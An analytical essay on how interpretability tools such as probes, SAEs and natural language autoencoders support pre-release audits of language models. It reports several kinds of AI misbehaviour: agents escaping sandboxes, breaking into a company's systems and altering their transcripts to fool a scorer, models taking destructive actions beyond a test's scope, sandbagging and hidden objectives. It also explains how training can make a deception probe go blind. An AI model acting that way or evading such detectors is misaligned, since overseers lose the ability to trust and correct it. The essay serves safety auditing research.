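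The team chose the earlier layer because previous research had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have such research to guide the choice. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, all read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Finding no weakness with such an NLA is therefore weak evidence about concepts that the model represents mainly in earlier layers. Training a separate NLA for each of several depths would help, but it would cost several times as much.

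### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Biologists have a way to estimate a total they can't count. They catch n₁ animals, mark them and release them, then catch n₂ animals and count the m that are marked. If marked animals make up the same share of the second catch as of the whole population, the population is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose an internal audit finds 20 weaknesses, a red team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The red team found 12 of the internal audit's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the two teams found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, which leaves 12 unseen. Even if the method's assumptions held, the overlap depends partly on chance, so the true total could easily be anywhere from 38 to about 60.

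The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the easy ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The table shows a model with 100 weaknesses, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. The figures are averages over many audits.

| Weaknesses | True number | Internal audit finds | Red team finds | Both find |
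|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 80 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

The auditors would again see 20, 30 and 12, and would again estimate a total of 50. That estimate implies that 12 weaknesses remain undiscovered, when 62 would. Weaknesses that neither team had a chance of finding would not affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If the internal audit found mostly concealed objectives and the red team found mostly jailbreaks, they might share only 2 findings, and the formula would give a total of 300. Auditors should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of weakness. They also have to keep the teams apart until both have finished, because a red team that follows up leads from the internal audit will find more of the weaknesses that audit already found. Keeping the teams apart conflicts with the most promising way to combine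 the methods, which is to use internal readings to decide what to test.

Researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues checked such estimates using documents that had known numbers of defects and had been inspected by professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5 to 16%.

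Comparing one internal audit with one red team is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many weaknesses a model has. Four or more independent audits would be better, though model weaknesses may vary more in how hard they are to find than mistakes in a 17-page specification do. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that estimates were too low when the method's assumptions weren't met, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Auditors lack that experience with language models because nobody has learned the true number of weaknesses in one.

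### The chance of meeting an unseen failure

A developer may care less about how many weaknesses remain than about how often users will encounter them, because ten faults in an obscure setting can affect fewer people than one on the sign-in page. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) use s/n to estimate the share of future failures that will come from undiscovered defects. Here n is the number of reports and s is the number of defects that appear in exactly one report. If testers saw 400 failures in 100,000 replayed conversations, and 12 kinds of failure occurred only once, then about 12/400 = 3% of future failures would be of a new kind, or about 12 in every 100,000 conversations.

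The authors call s/n an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate was below the true risk in nearly half of the samples of 25 reports. The reports must also come from ordinary use, so a red team's findings could not be used. The estimate also would not cover a malicious user who searches for new failures.

### Measuring recall with planted flaws

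Auditors can directly measure an audit's recall, the share of a model's weaknesses it finds, only when they know all the weaknesses in advance. In practice, that means planting them, as in AuditBench. Software engineers tried the same approach in the 1970s. They added artificial defects to a program and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real defects remained. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones.

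Planted flaws in language models may have the same problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mostly from the training method.

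Most model organisms learn their flaw in extra training after the model is otherwise finished. The most realistic of the seven methods instead repeats one stage of the model's original training, with some of the data altered to teach the flaw. The flaws in the resulting models were usually among the hardest to expose with an activation oracle or steering.

Distillation made quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 new models on replies from models that either had a quirk or were instructed to show one. An activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models distilled from a teacher trained to have it, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly to have it. They suggest that the texts usually used to train quirks into models have an unnatural style that leaves a readable trace in the activations. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary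 replies, so it may not acquire that trace.

Other remedies were less reliable. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which earlier research had recommended, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The results above come from an easier audit, in which the tools could compare each model with its original. The tools generally did worse without the original. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

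The study doesn't show that every planted flaw is too easy to find, because its models had only about a billion parameters and a preference for Italian food may not resemble a concealed objective. Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model, which can make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61). They saw a similar pattern in 80 models from another project after retraining them more gently. Nineteen models is a small sample, and general damage may affect other tools differently. But none of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed, including AuditBench, had fully reported whether its models could still chat normally.

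The training method used to plant weaknesses can therefore change an estimate of coverage as much as the audit does. Suppose an auditor finds 10 natural weaknesses with a tool that detects 41.1% of planted ones. The model has about 24 natural weaknesses if they are as easy to find as the planted ones overall, but about 61 if they are as hard to find as the quirks planted by distillation. Auditors could plant each flaw in several ways, including distillation, check that the models still work normally, and report the lowest recall along with the average.

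## Whether internal readings can be trusted

Auditors who count a model's weaknesses assume that their findings are real, but internal tools can mislead them. A tool may mislabel a concept, for example by labelling a feature "deception" when it responds to courtroom dialogue. Even a correctly labelled concept may be one that the model represents but does not use. The tool may also miss a concept that the model relies on.

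Each error needs a different test. An auditor can check a label on examples that played no part in choosing it. To learn whether a concept affects the model's output, the auditor strengthens, removes or replaces it and observes what changes. The auditor can't examine a concept that the tool missed, and so has to plant a known one in a model and see whether the tool finds it.

### Labels that fit only the common cases

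In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's early SAE experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers and labels written by a language model. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as expected. It was active for words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

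Layer 29 had a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was active for the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Steering therefore worked, but it showed that the feature's meaning differed from its label. An auditor who had tested steering only on sentences about drinks would probably have accepted the label.

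Automatic labelling can mislabel a feature because it relies on text where the feature is active. Suppose that text contains 98 uses of "coffee" for every two of "coffin". The label "coffee" would be right 98% of the time, and testing it on more text of the same kind would rarely expose the error. The auditor needs examples that distinguish between the competing explanations. For a feature labelled "deception", these might include an honest discussion of fraud and a deceptive message that contains no words about lying.

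Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. Some quite abstract labels, such as one for regret and sadness, fitted well. Features in the middle layers generally behaved best, but layer 18 had a feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that was active for photographic exposure.

Ronge and colleagues also found that the right steering strength varied from feature to feature. Anthropic had reported that a model's general abilities survived steering within a certain range, but Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a feature that had no effect on anything would also leave those abilities intact.

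### Comparisons with random directions

Researchers usually judge a whole SAE by a few standard scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether those scores can distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with features that are largely random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The team made three partly random versions:

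- The decoder's directions are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when to use each one.
- The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The encoder's weights are random and never change, so the SAE learns only the directions and how strong a signal each feature needs before it becomes active.

They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives their reported scores for the comparison.

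| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts by a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to what the model represents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small enough that a good score on any of these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. An SAE on the Gemma model has 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. With so many directions available, it could learn to use an arbitrary one whenever a concept appears. The feature's label would then describe the text accurately, even though its direction had no special role in the model.

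The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a concept's true direction could therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to that true direction. This objection doesn't apply to the version with fixed directions, which Korznikov and colleagues also describe as competitive.

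The same team ran the experiment with planted directions, and most SAE designs missed over 90% of those directions. The best-performing design allows only a fixed number of active features at a time. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left it fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

An auditor could use a partly random SAE as a control. If an investigator agent found as many weaknesses with the control as with the real SAE, its success would probably have come from the text and labels it read rather than from the model's own features. Training a partly random SAE took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

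Claims about the angles between concepts need a similar control. In 2025, researchers found that some of the concept geometry reported in language models also appears with random directions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Random unit vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular and about √2 apart, so any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. An auditor who finds such a triangle among three kinds of animal should check whether three meaningless groups of words also produce one.

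Overlap between concepts is much less likely to be due to chance. A cosine similarity of 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions is about 19 times the typical size for random directions, though the overlap could still come from something irrelevant that the prompts share, such as their format.

### False statements in NLA descriptions

An auditor can check many of the statements in an NLA's descriptions, because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description and judge whether they were true. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

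Most false claims were still related to the subject of the text. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations.

The NLA's training is a likely reason for these errors. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor does, and naming the wrong chronicle can help the reconstructor if it conveys the right period and country. When the team deleted individual claims, removing a false but related claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Training therefore does little to discourage wrong details that convey the right theme.

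The warm start may also contribute, because the instructions for writing its summaries encouraged specific examples. The verbaliser may keep adding specific details even when the activation does not contain them.

Repetition helps an auditor decide which claims to believe. The team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. If each description independently had a 70% chance of mentioning a real theme and a 20% chance of mentioning a particular false one, at least six of the ten would mention the real theme 85% of the time and the false one only 0.6% of the time. Real descriptions are not independent, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all, so some false claims will recur too.

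Another way to check a claim is to delete it and see how much worse the reconstructor's output becomes. Deleting a true claim generally did more harm than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

The wording of the auditor's question can affect an activation oracle's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLAs into oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, when asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name.

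### Claims about the model's thinking

All these checks test an NLA's claims about the text, but auditors can read the text themselves. They use an NLA to learn how the model interpreted it. Nobody knows how often an NLA's descriptions of the model's thinking are false, and they could be false more or less often than its claims about the text.

Claims about a model's thinking warrant more caution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries without seeing any activations, and the team acknowledges that this introduced unknown biases. Reinforcement learning should have removed some of the guesswork, but false claims about the text remained after the same training.

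The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it could draw conclusions that the audited model had not drawn. Given an activation that encodes an engineer, an affair and an imminent shutdown, it might itself recognise a well-known safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this kind of added inference the most worrying possibility. Probes and SAEs perform much simpler calculations, so they are less able to add inferences. However, the NLA's verbaliser receives only one activation at a time, so it has fewer clues to combine than a model that reads the whole conversation.

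A stronger test is to change the supposed thought and observe what the model does. In one experiment, the system prompt for Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, as they had when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

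The couplet edit contained the word the model was supposed to write, so it might simply have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" did not include odd numbers, so its result is better evidence that the NLA had described something the model used in choosing its answer. But the behaviour itself did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public API, and small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers.

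An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. For the couplet, the team also tried replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an NLA at the layer that earlier research had linked to planning. An auditor who intervenes at the wrong layer could therefore wrongly conclude that an important concept does not affect the output.

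Without an intervention, even an accurate reading may not show whether an influence on a model changed the outcome. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an investigation that found that natural language autoencoders can describe an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

Researchers sometimes replace part of a model with a more interpretable network and intervene on that instead. The result applies to the original model only if the two respond in the same way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that explanations based on such replacements are fragile. Its analysis also provides a way to certify some cases in which an explanation can be trusted.

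### Whether words can be a sound safeguard

Better tools might reduce these errors, but Mickens argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) that no safeguard that relies on interpreting a model in human language can be fully sound. In computer security, a sound safeguard never approves a system that breaks the rule the safeguard is meant to enforce. Mickens starts from evidence that neither a model's own words nor the verbal features researchers extract from its activations reliably reflect its internal computation.

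If a harmless computation and a harmful one receive the same description, no rule based only on descriptions can approve the first and reject the second. Ruling this out would require showing that every harmful computation gets a description distinguishable from those of harmless ones. Nobody has shown this for any current tool, and NLA training does not guarantee it. The reconstruction loss is an average, so descriptions could omit the details that distinguish a rare but dangerous computation with little increase in the loss.

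The argument applies to NLAs, labelled SAE features and written reasoning. It applies less directly to a probe, which returns a number and needs no description of what it reads. But people still choose the probe's training examples and name the property it detects, so a probe can also be unsound.

If Mickens is right, a clean reading can never prove that a model is safe, but readings can still be useful evidence, especially when independent methods agree. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and an NLA shows signs of the flaw in 60% of models that have it and 20% of models that don't. A positive reading raises the chance to 25%. Suppose a search of the training data also finds documents that point to the flaw for 50% of flawed models and 5% of the others. If that search is positive too, the chance rises to about 77%.

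That calculation assumes the two methods make independent errors. An SAE and an NLA that read the same layer may both miss whatever the model represents elsewhere. A verbaliser that began as a copy of the audited model may share its blind spots. The data search that followed up the NLA's reading of the Russian reply was better evidence than a second internal reading would have been, because it did not depend on the activations.

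Agreement between methods is less reassuring when none of them finds a flaw. In the hypothetical case, two negative results would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3%, and the remaining chance would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same hard-to-find flaws. A developer can follow up a positive finding by looking for its cause and testing a fix, but can't follow up a negative one in the same way.

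### Training a model against a detector

A trustworthy reading can become untrustworthy if the developer uses it in training. Suppose a probe detects deception well, so the developer penalises the model whenever the probe's score is high. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The penalty depends only on the score, so it does not favour the first outcome over the second.

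Training may have to change very little in a model to stop a probe's warnings while the model still deceives. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the probe scores it by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) and gives a warning above 3. A deceptive reply produces the activation (3, 4), which scores 5. If the later layers that produce the deception use only the first number, training can change the activation to (3, 0.25). The score falls to 2 and the warning stops, but the later layers still receive the 3, so the model still deceives. Real models have thousands of numbers per activation, which gives training many more ways to do this.

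Penalising the probe's score won't always have this effect. If later layers used exactly the direction that the probe reads, lowering the score would weaken the deception itself, at least until training moved the deception elsewhere. The score falls in both cases, so the developer can't use the same probe to tell them apart.

Using a detector to choose between finished models creates a milder version of the problem. Suppose every version of a model is deceptive, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. A developer who retrains until a version passes, up to ten times, has a 65% chance of approving a deceptive model, even if no version has learned anything about the detector. If the tenth version passes, a report that omits the nine failures would make the result look much better than it is.

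*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that people who deliberately try to evade detection can defeat even state-of-the-art internal detectors.

A developer can reserve one detector for the final audit and not use it for training or for choosing between versions of the model. This helps most if the reserved detector works differently from those used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples may read nearly the same direction, so training against one could make both unreliable. The developer can also take a model organism with known deception, train it against the first detector in the same way as the real model, and check whether the reserved detector still finds the deception. Tests on the real model also have to examine its outputs, because its score can fall without the model becoming less deceptive.

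## What an internal audit can justify in a decision to release a model

An auditor can tell the people deciding on a release that the model has a particular weakness, that a search of certain places found none, or that the model is safe. The last claim covers every situation the model will meet, including ones nobody has thought of.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What internal methods can supply |
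|---|---|---|
| We found this weakness | A failure that others can reproduce, or an internal cause whose removal changes the behaviour | Sometimes all of it |
| We looked here and found nothing | A record of the concepts, layers, tokens and prompts searched, and the share of known flaws the method detects | Most of it, if the auditor has tested the method on planted flaws |
| The model is safe | Proof that no harmful behaviour could have escaped the search, in any situation | Only a small part |

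One good example is enough to support the first claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data, and that finding was valid however much of the model they had left unexamined.

The second claim depends on how well the method works. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its conversations and an auditor checks n of them at random with a method that detects every case, the chance of finding no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean result on 1,000 conversations therefore gives 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in no more than about 0.3% of its conversations. If the method detects only a share s of cases, the limit rises to about 3/(ns), or 1.2% when s is a quarter. A clean result sets no limit if nobody has measured s.

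Anthropic learned in 2026 how narrow such a result can be. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which models had got into real companies' systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

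An internal audit that finds no problems can't show that a model is safe, because the auditor may have left out a concept, read the wrong layer or used a tool that missed something. Even a model with no internal sign of deception could recommend a fatal drug dose by mistake. Safety also depends on facts that are not in the activations, such as who uses the model and what it can control.

### What internal methods added before recent releases

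Using internal methods to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness raised its measured rate of misbehaviour in behavioural tests from 0% to roughly 8%. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the suppression as only a partial fix, so some awareness probably remained and even 8% could be too low. The increase still gave Anthropic a good reason not to treat the 0% as evidence of alignment.

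Anthropic had more internal evidence for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026. The system card, the document that describes a model's tests and their results, reports that Anthropic measured the model's unstated awareness of being evaluated, tested the effect of inhibiting its representations of being evaluated, and looked for unstated awareness of graders during training. *Evaluation Awareness*, a published note on the card, gives the main result. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the internal readings suggested that the model considered it might be in a test.

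The notes also break the result down by turn of conversation:

| Awareness of being tested | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both internal signs and a statement | 0.3% |

In about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness, the model did not state it, so a tester who read only the output would have missed nearly all of them. But the internal readings clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model did state it (0.3% of all turns, compared with 1.1%). If the method missed unstated awareness equally often, the true rate would be several times higher than the estimated 6.5%. False alarms, however, could have made that estimate too high.

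Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, along with its other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. This is a matter of judgement. The percentage does not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the inhibition tests matter more for a release decision.

Anthropic also monitored the model's internals during training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated system that periodically sampled training transcripts and checked SAE features for deception, distress and reward hacking. This could reveal a problem while there was still time to change the training. However, the SAE read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*. In the auditing game with 52 planted biases, NLAs at that depth revealed individual biases but not the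 idea that connected them.

Internal readings helped to explain behaviour that testers had already seen in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model more about what the rules forbid would probably not help much, and the developer would have to change how the model weighs the rules against finishing the task.

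Internal readings of Mythos 5.2 often linked the model's awareness of testing to its choices, but did not show how large the effect was. So far, internal methods have given the people who decide on releases more reasons to doubt good test results than to trust them.

### Why Anthropic and METR rate the risk low

Internal evidence plays only a small role in Anthropic's overall risk assessments. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview's own misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It considered the possibility that a model might avoid suspicious behavior for many months because it can't risk getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because they seemed too poor at acting covertly. It added that a "limited amount" of internal investigation of recent models gave further reassurance.

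Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe misalignment that would affect a model in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the way Anthropic trained the models, and the alignment assessment. Internal readings mainly inform the assessment, so even perfect readings would strengthen only part of the case.

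Anthropic later rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of what models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it explained that these incidents had made it less certain.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led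 METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR accepted roughly that the model is safe for now, without accepting that the search for misalignment had been good enough. This is reasonable, since a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is a small risk whatever its goals. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, as METR's November review of a different part of the report, on the automation of AI research, already suggests. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

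Behavioural evidence also becomes weaker as models become more capable, because a model that can act covertly can probably pass more tests. Developers would then need stronger evidence from internal methods, which now provide only limited support.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's publications about its releases rely more on what models write. It has published forecasts based on replayed conversations, and it measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey notes that, by OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published results on which internal methods work. These publications don't show how much internal testing either company does privately.

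When investigators can't examine a model's internals, they may have to rely on records the model has altered, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

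Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its researchers couldn't either. Recording activations requires running the model, so nobody could check whether its internals supported the written account.

But the incident is at least as good an argument for ordinary monitoring. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also did not intend to put the model into production, since it was a research model, so an audit before release might never have covered it. A developer who wants to prevent such incidents has to audit models before using them internally.

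### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests related to the real goal. It cites the team's own work on SAEs as a warning. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but it later concluded that this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. The team had also predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be wrong. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team's leader used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue that simple steering can do more than complicated methods.

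One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but judge the results against black-box methods that don't require that work. Researchers may then abandon methods that improve understanding but don't outperform the black-box ones.

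For a release decision, the DeepMind team's approach seems right in the short term, because a developer needs tools that find flaws in the current model. The critics have a point about the longer term, because a nearly complete account of how a network works is one of the few things that could bring an auditor closer to claiming that a model is safe. The DeepMind team still considers such an account far out of reach, but it does not rule out that others will succeed with enough time.

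Anthropic's team changed its priorities for similar reasons. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes an increased need to monitor activations directly as models write out less of their reasoning. Such monitoring would make the audit before release less decisive, since the developer would keep checking the model after release.

The other priority is investigating incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, a natural question for interpretability. Internal methods are also easier to apply in these investigations because the investigator, unlike an auditor before release, already has a transcript of the incident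 and knows which moments to examine.

### Whether internal evidence can give regulators what they ask for

Some laws seem to require more than behavioural tests can show. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. For each one, they compared the level of access to a model that its evidence seems to assume with the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. There is an "audit gap" wherever evaluators get less access than the evidence assumes. All seven of their main examples had a gap, and they rated California's law worst because its claims about catastrophic capabilities assume access that outside evaluators don't have.

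These ratings depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. A company may be able to comply with such a law through documents and its own assurances. The audit gap concerns whether anyone independent can check the company's claims, not whether the company has broken the law.

Their main argument is about claims that a model lacks some property. A test can show that a model has an ability, and can put reasonable limits on a well-defined problem such as demographic bias. But a model that hides an objective during testing can behave the same way as a model without one. If both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the observed results, the tests provide no evidence about whether there is a hidden objective. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance of one before the tests should still think so afterwards.

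This argument is correct for a model that hides perfectly, but many flawed models don't. Sam Bowman identified three saboteurs from their transcripts, and the best behavioural tools beat the internal ones on AuditBench. A clean behavioural record therefore makes a badly hidden objective less likely. The argument is strongest for skilled concealment, as in the sandbagging contest, where the testers failed to identify most of the models correctly. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

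Another objection is that aviation regulators also accept estimates of risk instead of proof. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than anyone knows about how language models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet.

An internal audit that finds nothing could lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden objective, but the size of the drop depends on how many such models the detector catches. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. If a detector worked that well on models with hidden objectives, missing 5% of them, a negative result would lower a 10% chance of a hidden objective to about 0.6%. But those probes detected deception while it was happening, and they may have nothing to detect in a model whose hidden objective has no bearing on the current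 task. If the detector flagged only 20% of models with hidden objectives, a negative result would lower the chance from 10% to only about 8%.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal methods aren't mature enough to close the gap alone, and they propose a pilot. A developer would make a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons", and support it in three ways:

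- A probe would have to recognise the relevant prompts, with a score of at least 0.95 for ranking a random relevant prompt above a random irrelevant one.
- The developer would disable the components it thinks are responsible for the refusals, and the refusal rate would have to fall by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the training produced the mechanism.

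An independent verifier would repeat all this in a secure computing environment with a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the claim failed.

The pilot would improve on a developer's unsupported assurance, and agreement between three kinds of evidence is harder to fake than one good probe score. But it wouldn't test the kind of claim that motivates the paper. Its rules require a claim that the verifier can check with a set of test cases. Claims about refusals can be checked this way, but nobody has test cases that would settle whether a model has a hidden objective. The pilot could therefore help explain why a model refuses without showing that it conceals nothing.

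Seth and Sankarapu think secure environments can handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set of tests on models with more than 400 billion. Developers might also train a model to have a tidy mechanism that passes the tests but does little in real use. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments ask for narrower claims. For example, a law could require a developer to report where it looked, what share of planted flaws its methods detected and what it found.

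### What outside auditors can see

Outsiders can check such a report only if the developer gives them access. These arrangements have changed quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Jurkovic and colleagues had much less information for METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither.

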